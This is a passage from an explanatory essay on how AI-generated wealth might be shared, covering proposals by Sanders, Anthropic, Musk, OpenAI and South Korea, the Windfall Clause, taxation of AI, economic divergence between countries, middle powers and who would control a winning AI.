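Ideas in Britain and South Korea are less developed. Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that people in government were talking about a basic income for workers whose industries AI disrupts. It was not official policy, and he did not say how much it would pay, how it would be funded or who would qualify.

Lee Jae-myung, now South Korea's president, suggested in March 2025 that if the country produced a company like Nvidia, private investors could own 70% of it and all citizens could share the other 30%. His government has since set up a fund of 150 trillion won, roughly $100 billion, to invest in AI, chips and other industries over five years. The government planned to let ordinary savers invest 600 billion won a year in the fund and to absorb some of their losses. Koreans without savings would get nothing from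 this, so it is much less generous to them than Lee's original idea.

### Who counts as the public

The table sets out how each scheme describes its recipients.

| Scheme | Size | Who pays | Status | Who would qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | Owners of large AI companies | Introduced in June 2026 | "The American people", with details left to Congress |
| Anthropic's fund | About $56 billion at the IPO price | Anthropic's shareholders | Announced in October 2026, subject to their approval | No rule yet, and no limit by country |
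| Musk's shares | About $10.5 billion | Musk | Promised for 2027 | "Every kid in America" |
| OpenAI's public fund | Not stated | Governments and AI companies | Idea for discussion | Every citizen |
| Lee's 30% stake | Not stated | A future Korean company | Idea from 2025 | All Korean citizens |

The wording of the American proposals leaves it unclear who would qualify. Sanders's bill promises payments to "the American people" and a decent standard of living to "every man, woman and child in the United States". A Filipino nurse in Ohio is clearly in the second group but perhaps not the first, while an American living in Seoul is in the first but not the second. The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026) says in one place that the money would go to every American and in another that it would go to citizens. Berkowitz notes that Musk hasn't explained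 whether his offer covers all children in the country or only citizens.

Congress has used different rules to decide who is eligible for payments. In 2020, it sent pandemic payments to citizens and most resident foreigners who had a Social Security number, which left out many immigrants who paid tax with a different number. Americans living abroad were also eligible. In 2025, it created "Trump accounts", which hold shares for children until they grow up and are the closest thing the United States has to universal basic capital. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each American citizen born between 2025 and 2028. Children who aren't citizens don't get the $1,000, even if they have lived in the United States since infancy.

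Excluding the about 25 million noncitizens in the United States from Sanders's scheme would raise everyone else's payment only from about $1,020 to $1,100. In Qatar, excluding noncitizens multiplies each citizen's share by roughly eight. American voters therefore have a much weaker financial motive to exclude migrants than Qataris do, though they may have other motives.

The strongest argument for paying all residents, not only citizens, is that noncitizens also lose jobs to AI, pay higher electricity bills and pay local taxes. But paying everyone who lives in a country may attract more people to it, particularly if wages have vanished elsewhere. A government could make new residents wait before they qualify, as Alaska does for a year, or let fewer people in.

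Citizenship would be a more secure basis for payments than residence, for those who have it. A citizen can move abroad without losing the claim, and most governments find it hard to take citizenship away. But most migrants live in rich countries because an employer wanted their work. If a machine replaces a Filipino nurse, she may lose her right to stay, and with it any payment based on residence, just when she needs it.

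The type of payment also matters. A basic income for residents ends when a person leaves or is made to leave the country, but someone who has received a share can keep it. If Musk includes every child present in 2027, a Filipino child who returns to Manila in 2028 will still own part of SpaceX. A single year of generous eligibility rules could therefore give migrants a lasting asset.

### The Windfall Clause and people abroad

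None of the government schemes would pay people in other countries. If the $350 billion a year from Sanders's fund were divided among all 8.2 billion people in the world, each would receive about $43. That is two weeks' income for someone living on three dollars a day, but each American would get nearly $1,000 less than if the fund paid only Americans. Voters in one country are unlikely to choose that, so most proposals to share AI wealth with the whole world would have companies do it.

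The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). An AI company would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they became enormous compared with the world economy, and the money would benefit people everywhere. In the paper's example, a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

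World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the first $120 billion of profit would be exempt. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would owe anything yet. A company with profits equal to 5% of world output, or $6 trillion, would owe about $970 billion. That is $118 for each person in the world, nearly three times what each would get from a worldwide split of the returns on Sanders's fund.

The clause depends on companies signing early. While many companies are competing and none knows which will win, the promise costs each of them little and may earn goodwill from staff, customers and governments. Once a company has won, signing could cost it a lot. Even a company that has already signed may try to shift its profits elsewhere, and a government could take them before they are paid out.

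No leading AI developer has publicly adopted the clause. In 2019 OpenAI adopted a similar rule, which capped investors' returns (at 100 times their money for the first investors) and gave anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it removed the cap and instead gave the non-profit ordinary shares, plus a right to more if the company's value rises enormously. Anthropic's fund resembles the clause because its share can grow with the company's success, but the board decides each increase, whereas the clause would be a binding contract. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, still list windfall clauses among the ways to prepare for the loss of wages.

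### Can only the host country tax AI?

A government in a country without AI companies may have no such gift to rely on, and it would find it difficult to tax the profits itself. Companies pay most profit tax where they have, or claim to have, their headquarters, staff and equipment. An AI company in California can serve a customer in Nigeria without having any of these there.

International agreements have not solved this. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from its main rules. Some countries have tried taxing the sales of foreign technology companies instead. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

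A government can tax what its own people buy, even from an AI company with no office in the country. If a Nigerian pays $20 for an AI subscription, Nigeria can add value-added tax to the price, as many countries already do for foreign software. But Nigerian customers, rather than shareholders in California, will probably bear most of the cost. The tax can move money from Nigerians who spend a lot to those who have little, but it can't do much about the gap between Nigeria and the United States. It will also raise little in a country where people have lost their wages, because they will have less to spend.

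A country that can't tax a company could still receive some of its profits by owning shares. Trammell and Ho point out that a fund keeps collecting dividends wherever a company does business. Norway has a fund that owns shares in companies it has no power to tax, but it bought them with oil money, which most of the countries that would need such a fund don't have.

### When capital can move quickly

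Host countries may lose their advantage too. A factory today needs workers, and those workers can't easily follow it to a country with lower taxes. A robot factory mainly needs land, energy and materials, so its owner can choose from more places.

Faster growth would also increase the gain from moving capital to a country with lower taxes. Suppose one country taxes income from capital at 20%, its neighbour doesn't tax it, and an owner reinvests everything. If capital earns 5% a year, moving it to the neighbour makes the owner 10% richer after ten years than staying would. If it earns 50%, moving makes the owner about twice as rich, so it would be worth doing even if almost half of the machines were lost on the way. This is a strong reason to make a capital tax global, as Trammell and Patel want, because any country outside the agreement would gain by undercutting the rest.

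Governments have some leverage in the meantime, because data centres are slow to move and the American government can decide where many AI chips go. The United States also taxes its citizens wherever they live, which hardly any other country does, and it taxes many rich people who give up their citizenship as if they had sold all their assets. A French shareholder can often escape French income tax on dividends by moving to Dubai, while an American who moves there must still file a US tax return. Citizenship can therefore determine who pays for a scheme as well as who benefits from it.

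### Which taxes would survive

Korinek and Lockwood examine which taxes a government could still use as AI replaced labour. They divide the change into two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still account for most consumption. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of the world's resources for their own purposes.

| Tax | Today | Little income from work | AI systems use most resources |
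|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Main source | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Consumption | Supporting | Main source | Irrelevant |
| Income from capital | Supporting | Supporting | Main source |

A tax on consumption can reach the wealth of rich owners. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant tax on consumption has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off levy on the wealth people start with. If t is the rate added to prices, the equivalent rate on wages and initial wealth is t/(1+t), so a 25% tax on everything people buy is like taking 20% of both. An owner with $1 million and no wage could buy goods priced at only $800,000 before tax. Letting the money grow first would not change the share lost to tax.

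Because the consumption tax doesn't penalise people for saving, it doesn't discourage them from building more data centres. It also falls on poor people, so the government has to pay the money back out to compensate them. If everyone receives the same amount, people who spend little get back more than they paid. But if only citizens receive the payment, migrants could lose badly, because they would be taxed on everything they buy to help fund payments they can't receive.

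Most rich countries already have a value-added tax that they could raise. The United States, the leading AI country, has no national one, though most states have sales taxes. It is therefore less prepared to use the tax that Korinek and Lockwood expect to matter most.

They also favour heavy taxes on rents, meaning returns above what investors needed to make an investment worthwhile. A company would still build its data centre if the government took only the excess. But the excess is hard to identify, because what looks like one may be compensation for a risk on which most investors lost money. The normal return is harder to tax without reducing investment, and American corporate tax mostly exempts it by letting companies deduct depreciation and interest. A tax on robots or computing power used by businesses could also reduce investment, so it is a poor choice in the first stage, though a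 tax on AI services sold to consumers works much like any other consumption tax.

In the second stage, people no longer buy most of what the economy produces, so a tax on their spending does not cover that output. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to managing a forest or a fishery, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%.

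Suppose capital is worth 100 and grows by 10% a year. Taking all of the growth gives people 10 a year forever. Taking 4% of the capital each year gives them only 4 in the first year, but the capital keeps growing by about 6% a year, so the yearly payment passes 10 after sixteen years and reaches 23 after thirty. People who lost their wages in the first year would still have good reason to prefer the 10. Either way, the payments continue only if people can still make AI systems pay.

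### The case against public stakes

A public stake in AI companies has advantages over a tax. Korinek and Lockwood see it as insurance, since it pays little if AI disappoints and much more if AI takes over people's work. They regard a one-off surprise levy on existing wealth as impractical because, although it doesn't discourage investment already made, investors who have seen one such levy will expect another.

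Sanders's bill goes further than a one-off levy because it also applies to every share a company issues afterwards. Suppose a company sells $10 million of new shares to build a data centre. It must give the Treasury another $10 million of shares for free. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the older private shareholders end up $5 million poorer and the Treasury $5 million richer. Those shareholders would break even only if the data centre were worth $20 million. Companies could avoid this by borrowing or using their profits, but a young company without profits would struggle to do either.

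Other critics worry about how owning part of the AI industry would affect the government. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want a public stake to protect them from regulation and Chinese competition. Abdullahi also points out that the government would have a conflict of interest in regulating a company it partly owns. This conflict wouldn't be unique to AI, since the Trump administration has already taken stakes in Intel, US Steel and several other companies.

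A financial stake in AI companies could influence voters as well as officials. Under Sanders's scheme, a safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by a tenth would cost each American about $100 a year, which is unlikely to change many votes. But if the payments grew large enough to replace wages, the same rule would cost a family of four more than $6,000. Americans would also have a reason to oppose cheap foreign models and foreign taxes on AI companies, even though both could help people in other countries.

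Zuckerman cites economists from the left and right who object that the American government runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow money to invest. This is a good argument against buying shares, but a weaker one against schemes in which companies give them away. Futurism objects more broadly that OpenAI's plan would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts when they could have unemployment insurance or a basic income instead. A fund that owned many kinds of companies would reduce this risk, as OpenAI suggests, but a fund holding only AI shares, like the one in Sanders's bill, would not.

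*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that a 5% stake is either a share of hype or far too little to make up for the damage. If AI companies stay near their present value, the payment would be about $100 a year, which would not help someone who has lost a job. If they grow fifty times as valuable because they have replaced most workers, the payment would be $5,000 a year, less than a tenth of the median wage. The companies' other owners, including foreign ones, would hold the remaining 95%.

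### What the public thinks

Americans have been divided over basic income, and less supportive of it than people in Canada and Britain. In a 2019 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 43% of people in the United States supported a basic income to help workers who lost their jobs to AI, compared with 75% in Canada and 77% in Britain. In 2017, 48% of Americans had supported it. About 80% of those supporters thought companies benefiting from AI should pay higher taxes to fund it, while fewer than half were willing to pay more themselves.

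In 2020, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about paying every adult citizen $1,000 a month, whether or not they worked. Overall, 45% were in favour and 54% against, though about two-thirds of adults under 30 supported it. That payment would be nearly twelve times what Sanders's fund could provide.

These surveys predate ChatGPT, so respondents had not yet seen AI do much office work. They are better evidence of how the countries differed than of what voters would accept now. Pew's question limited the payment to citizens, so its results don't show whether Americans would support giving it to migrants living in the US.

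## Whether the leading countries would leave the others behind

Most proposals for sharing AI wealth would share it only within one country, so what a person in Nigeria or Portugal receives may depend on how well their own country does. Advanced AI could stop poor countries from catching up with rich ones, and it might even let one country produce nearly all of the world's output.

### Why poor countries have caught up

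For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel explain that a rich country has to develop new technology to grow, while a poor one can import existing machines and methods. Using them well takes schools and institutions that many countries have struggled to build. But the possible gain is large, because poor countries have many workers with very little equipment.

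Suppose country A has 32 units of capital per worker and country B has 1, and output per worker is capital per worker to the power of 0.4 (the earlier CES function with an elasticity of 1). A produces 4 units per worker and B produces 1. At the margin, an extra unit of capital adds 0.05 a year to output in A but 0.40 in B. If both countries reinvest a fifth of their output and no capital wears out, capital grows by 2.5% a year in A and 20% in B, so B catches up.

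If machines could run themselves, and each unit of capital produced 1 a year without any workers, A would produce 32 and B would still produce 1. Both would grow by 20% a year, so the gap would stay at 32 to 1. Trammell and Patel, who credit this point to Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), expect that, as a first approximation, countries' incomes per person will stay in proportion to the capital per person they start with. The example exaggerates the sudden jump because real countries also differ in technology and skills, which makes gaps in capital closer to gaps in income.

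Foreign companies could still build robot factories in B, since the factories wouldn't need skilled workers. B's output would rise, but the profits would go abroad unless its government managed to tax them.

Some countries could sell natural resources to the automated economy, as the Gulf states do with energy. But resources earn only about 5% of world income, or $6 trillion of $120 trillion, and that share shows few signs of rising. If the poorer half of the world's people owned every mine, oil field and farm, they would get about $1,460 each a year, far less than they live on now. They also don't own all of these resources. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's, for example. Trammell and Patel think resources' share of world income could eventually approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the available land, but that may be a long way off.

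### Estimates for the next ten years

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) study a much milder change, in which AI makes workers more productive and replaces some of them. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, start with an assumed productivity gain for one country and scale it for the others:

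Gain = benchmark gain × (exposure × preparedness) / (benchmark exposure × benchmark preparedness) × access

Exposure is the share of jobs that AI could strongly affect, about 60% in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is 1 if a country can get the chips and models it needs. A country with half the exposure and half the preparedness of the United States would therefore get a quarter of the US productivity gain. Cerutti and colleagues put these gains into a model of world trade and investment to estimate how much AI would raise output after ten years.

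| Region | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The United States gains twice as much in percentage terms as low-income countries, but the ratio between their incomes hardly changes. If American income per person started at 20 times that of a low-income country, it would end at about 20.5 times in the high case. A poor country that grew one percentage point a year faster than the United States for other reasons would reverse that increase in under three years.

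If low-income countries and emerging economies other than China had only half the access, their gains would shrink by about one percentage point. The American gain would then be more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation in poorer countries would narrow the differences without removing them.

The model leaves out some of the most important factors, including foreign ownership, unemployment and inequality within countries. Without foreign ownership, it can't account for profits earned in Kenya going to shareholders in California. It counts high exposure to AI as an advantage because a country with many office jobs has more work that AI can speed up, but some of those workers could lose their jobs as a result. Even the high case assumes that AI raises American productivity by only 4.3% over the decade, so it isn't a forecast for advanced AI.

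Other researchers also expect richer countries to gain first. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, use data on 16 industries in 56 economies and expect generative AI to widen income gaps in the near term. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, expect richer Asian economies to adopt AI earlier while poorer ones face rising costs of capital. They describe this divergence as temporary but possibly long-lasting. Within each country, they expect older people with assets to gain more than young workers.

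The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, says AI could raise world growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade. That would add about 5% to output in total, slightly more than the high case above. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), she also says advanced economies are three times better equipped with digital infrastructure than low-income ones. For now, spending on data centres mainly helps the countries that supply them. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that countries producing chips and servers have coped better than others with tariffs and high energy prices. A worker in Taiwan can benefit from this spending even if no Taiwanese company builds a frontier model.

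UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could undo half a century of convergence if governments don't act. It also says AI could raise growth in Asia and the Pacific by around two percentage points a year. That is four times Georgieva's figure for the whole world, so both estimates can be right only if the region gains far more than others.

AI's spread so far gives reason for both hope and worry. According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But those countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so only about one person in eight there used AI, compared with roughly one in four elsewhere. In many low-income countries, the share was closer to one in twenty.

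The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is more hopeful. It calls AI a rare path to prosperity for developing economies, which can benefit without building giant models if they adapt AI to local languages and needs. A nurse in a village clinic could gain a lot from an AI that works in her language and has a list of the drugs the clinic stocks. That hope depends on people still having useful work for AI to improve.

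### Growth that speeds up

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the leading AI country could grow to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. He calls his answers tentative. In recent history, economies have doubled about every thirty years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, one that is eight times as large stays eight times as large. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which then produce more output. Growth could then keep accelerating, though Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed it up much.

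He uses the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years that have passed, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the growth rate is k × Y, so an economy three times as large grows three times as fast. If k is 0.01, economies that start at 3 and 1 grow at first by 3% and 1% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
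|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.11 | 3.9 to 1 | 79% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 30 | 30 | 1.43 | 21 to 1 | 95% |
| 33 | 300 | 1.49 | 201 to 1 | 99.5% |

Four months after the last row, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output. That is impossible, so the equation can apply only until limits on energy, materials or technology slow growth. The smaller economy never shrinks, and after thirty years it is 43% larger, but its share of the total has fallen from 25% to less than 5%.

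### Trade and foreign suppliers

Countries aren't sealed off from one another, although this example assumes they are. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded freely among themselves, together they would be the economy that starts at 3, and the United States would be the one left behind. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

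Davidson thinks the United States could use its lead in AI to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share is already a quarter, so it can't rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the share would reach about 73%, close to Davidson's figure of 70%. China could also pass half if it took the lead in AI. The United States and its allies already produce more than half if they act as one bloc.

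No country makes everything it needs, however. American companies rely on chip-making machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and replacing them would mean rediscovering decades of engineering. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that produced more than half of world output before the break would still do so afterwards. If its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about nineteen months. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

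This may understate the sacrifice involved in outgrowing the world. A fall in output to a third of its previous level would be far worse than the Great Depression, and a government would have to accept it based on a forecast. But a government whose economy was already growing extremely fast might consider the risk worth taking.

### Copying the leader

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Inventing something is usually harder than copying it, which helped Japan and China grow quickly in the twentieth century. If both economies in the example could use everything either discovered, both growth rates would depend on their combined output. Both would start at 4% a year, and the ratio would stay at 3 to 1.

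Competitors can distil a model once it is on sale, and they can take apart any robot they buy. The leading country could ban such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals. Americans might also object to making themselves and other democracies poorer for the sake of dominance.

Davidson expects much of the new production to take place outside the United States. The United States might have most of the AI, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. An American AI could tell workers in a German factory how to build robots, which could then build more robots there. If several AI companies competed for the factory's business, its German owners might keep much of the profit. An AI company with no competitors could take most of it, and might eventually buy the factory.

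Copying could still be too slow. If AI made American inventors a hundred times faster, and German engineers without comparable AI took a year to copy a robot, their copy would be out of date by a century of progress at the old pace. They could catch up much faster if they could rent good AI to do the copying, so how far behind they fall depends heavily on which models they are allowed to use.

Trammell and Patel add that the country that pulls ahead might not be the one that invented the AI. If robot factories can operate anywhere, a country with very low taxes could attract so much capital that it outgrew the rest and no longer had to fear sanctions.

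### Fear of being next

A bloc that outgrows the rest of the world might later split in the same way. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of output. If 51 of them trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first group.

This is unlikely to stop a single country, because its government can prevent half the economy from breaking away. A bloc united by an ideology such as democracy might also trust its members not to turn on one another. Some governments might take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do.

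Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to make that effort, by extending today's export controls to leave authoritarian countries behind. Most Canadians and Japanese might then gain along with Americans. A small group that had seized power could also attempt it, since it could override companies that wanted to sell abroad, and in that case every country's citizens might lose out to a few people in Washington.

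A country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have vastly more energy than anyone on the ground. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of these resources, which would leave its share unchanged. But if it claimed 90% during a temporary lead, other countries could match its technology later and still never catch up.

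### One company instead of a country

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might gain by being first to automate AI research and then buying most of the available chips. That would give it nearly all of the world's most capable mental labour, but it would still need factories, machines and power stations.

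The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far too much for a company to buy. The company would have to start with some and have its machines build more. If it had $1 trillion of capital that doubled every month for nine months, it would have

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

and would own more than everyone else put together. It would have to finish before a rival developed equally good AI.

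Davidson considers this unlikely because he expects physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months, and the nine doublings would take nine years. The company's government would also have strong security reasons to stop it. But a company can coordinate its staff more easily than a country can, and it can refuse any sale that would help competitors. Davidson later added that the scenario was more plausible than he had first thought, because the company might by then have used AI to develop systems well beyond AGI. If the company succeeded, who gained would depend on who owned and controlled it, and most citizens of its home country would be as far behind as people elsewhere.

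### Middle powers

A middle power is a country with some economic or diplomatic weight that doesn't build its own frontier models. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht applies the term to most advanced economies other than the United States and China. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht argues that these countries will by default bear all the risks of AI and get as little of the benefit as possible. For example, hackers with powerful AI could attack a hospital in Rotterdam whether or not the Dutch had built any, while most of the profits from AI went to California.

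Leicht doesn't expect people in middle powers to become poor soon, because they could buy better and cheaper American products. He worries more about their governments' loss of power. If Europe came to depend on American AI while the United States needed little from Europe, Washington could threaten to cut off Europe's access while losing little itself. At the extreme, European countries might be unable to refuse a demand for land or a military base.

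The other countries' strongest leverage now is in chips. The Netherlands and Japan make machinery that chip factories need, and South Korea makes much of the memory. Together they could offer to keep supplying the United States in return for a guaranteed share of the finished chips. But each might prefer a private deal with Washington, which could also retaliate with tariffs or by withholding intelligence.

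Countries with land and electricity can offer data centre sites in exchange for the equal access to models that Leicht recommends. He thinks a country that could get a gigawatt of capacity running within one to two years would have a good chance of such a deal. He prefers contracts with companies to agreements with the US government, because the government can bring other disputes into the talks, as it did with food standards in its technology deal with Britain. A company with a valuable data centre abroad would also have a reason to lobby Washington against cutting off the host country.

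Factories could be a more lasting advantage. AI can design a new robot or medicine, but someone has to make it, test it and report what went wrong. Leicht thinks a factory that can do this quickly, with plenty of sensors and skilled staff, may be almost as hard to build as the AI itself. He wants governments to screen foreign buyers, because a family that owns a German engineering firm might sell it for a few billion euros before anyone realises what it is worth. The family would be rich, but the firm's employees and the German government would lose their best claim on the AI economy.

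Large markets also give countries bargaining power, since AI companies want customers. But blocking American models would be dangerous, because local companies would have to compete using worse AI. Minerals provide less leverage than it may seem. Resources earn little of the world's income, and Leicht cites them as an example of what a much stronger country could demand.

Middle powers could also build a frontier model together, though Leicht expects that they won't. Leicht estimates that the project would cost $500 billion over four years, and that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion. It would ideally include the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. They could afford the $500 billion, which is about $160 a year for each of their roughly 770 million people. But they would need around three million of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, and the United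 States could block the sale.

A cheaper option for middle powers is to use American models better than other countries do. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This could make their people better off for years, but it depends on American companies and officials continuing to let them use the models.

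### Whose fate would depend on their country

A wider gap between countries would make nationality a better predictor of income, but perhaps not the best one. In the two-country example at the start, A's income was five times B's. The table shows the share of inequality that nationality would explain if the gap widened to 21 to 1, the ratio that Davidson's equation gives after thirty years.

| | Gap of 5 to 1 | Gap of 21 to 1 |
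|---|---|---|
| Labour share 60% | 36% | 54% |
| Labour share zero | 10% | 18% |
| Labour share zero, 20% tax paid to citizens | 14% | 26% |

Country would explain more than half of all inequality if people still earned wages. Without wages, ownership would explain far more than country, even if one country were 21 times as rich as the other.

Non-owners living on payments from their own government would receive 21 times as much in A as in B. Officials and soldiers in the poorer country would also lose standing, because other states could ignore the one they served. A factory worker in a middle power would depend heavily on whether the country kept its factories, but the factory's owner could sell to an American buyer and invest the money in the leading country.

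A Kenyan who owned shares in the leading country's companies could do better than most of that country's citizens. The shares would protect their owner only as long as the leading country respected foreigners' property, and Kenyans cannot vote there.

Until now, poor people have also been able to benefit from a rich country's success by moving there to work. A gap of 21 to 1 would give them more incentive to move, but under full automation employers would have no reason to sponsor their visas.

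## Whether a country's victory in the AI race would reach its people

If the United States pulled far ahead of other countries in AI, a cleaner in Ohio would gain financially only if some of the resulting wealth reached people without shares or influence. People who most want America to win the AI race mostly argue from security and freedom rather than income. That strengthens their case, because protection from invasion covers everyone in the country, including those who own no shares.

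### The case for keeping democracies ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. To show the effect of even a smaller lead, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition's weapons were twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but it lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks, while the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, perhaps even against a country with nuclear weapons, because swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its weapons before launch.

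He also fears that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule at home permanent, using obedient robot police and lie detectors that hardly ever fail.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to be about two years ahead, because a country only two months ahead couldn't slow down to make its AI safe without risking its lead. Under his plan, once the United States was certain to win, it would offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference if they accepted limits on dangerous AI.

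Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reaches a similar conclusion in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips, defend one another and keep chips from adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) similarly calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese rivals couldn't get chips, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

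For people without capital, protection from conquest is the best reason to care which country wins. Dividends go only to shareholders, but if China conquered Taiwan, everyone there would live under new rulers, whatever they owned. A rich family might move its money abroad beforehand, and perhaps leave too. Poor people may therefore depend more than rich people on their country's defence.

### Who would control the winning AI

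The argument assumes that whoever held the AI would keep using it for the public. In *IV. The Project*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies will merge their work into a project led by the US government, perhaps with contracts like those Boeing has for bombers. He thinks it would be reckless to leave the military power of advanced AI to a chief executive. He points out that the US armed forces could already seize power or kill nearly every American civilian, but courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders prevent this. These safeguards have lasted for hundreds of years, he argues, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

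Amodei doesn't think governments or companies can safely have sole control of advanced AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he ranks the groups he fears might misuse AI to seize or hold power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He worries that democratic governments could get around their own safeguards because AI tools need so few people to operate them.

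His remedies would update those safeguards. A court or legal panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and Congress would ban their use inside the country. Anyone facing legal action by the government, such as a nurse accused of tax fraud, would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing undermines itself. If an AI were strong enough to defeat every foreign army, the few people who controlled it could also defeat everyone at home. A race would make this more likely, because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, leaving little time for Congress or the public to decide how to restrain it.

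Even *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which supports a national project, warns that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". It recommends something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. That is an odd model, since an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval. Officers still have to carry out that order, but an AI system might be able to act without them.

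If the courts kept their power, being American would matter a great deal. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, intelligence agencies can collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person, but they can't target Americans or permanent residents this way. Amodei's ban on autonomous weapons would likewise apply only at home. If the courts lost their power, Americans outside the winning group would be as exposed as foreigners.

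### One country, many interests

Companies and officials decide who gets chips and models, and even within one country they often want opposite things. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic wants tighter limits on what China can buy. Each company would benefit from the policy it recommends. Google and Microsoft compete far more directly with each other for chips and customers than they do with China's Alibaba.

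An American AI company now does more for Americans than a Chinese one would. It pays taxes and hires people in the United States, obeys American regulators, and could supply the government in a war. Its military value might well last, but under full automation the company would hire few people, and its taxes would help those without jobs only if the government spent the money on them.

Some companies also cite the race to argue for things they would want anyway. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner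 launched an investment fund that mainly buys into energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage more than $1.5 billion. Investors can profit from a race long before any country wins it, though the security argument could still be right.

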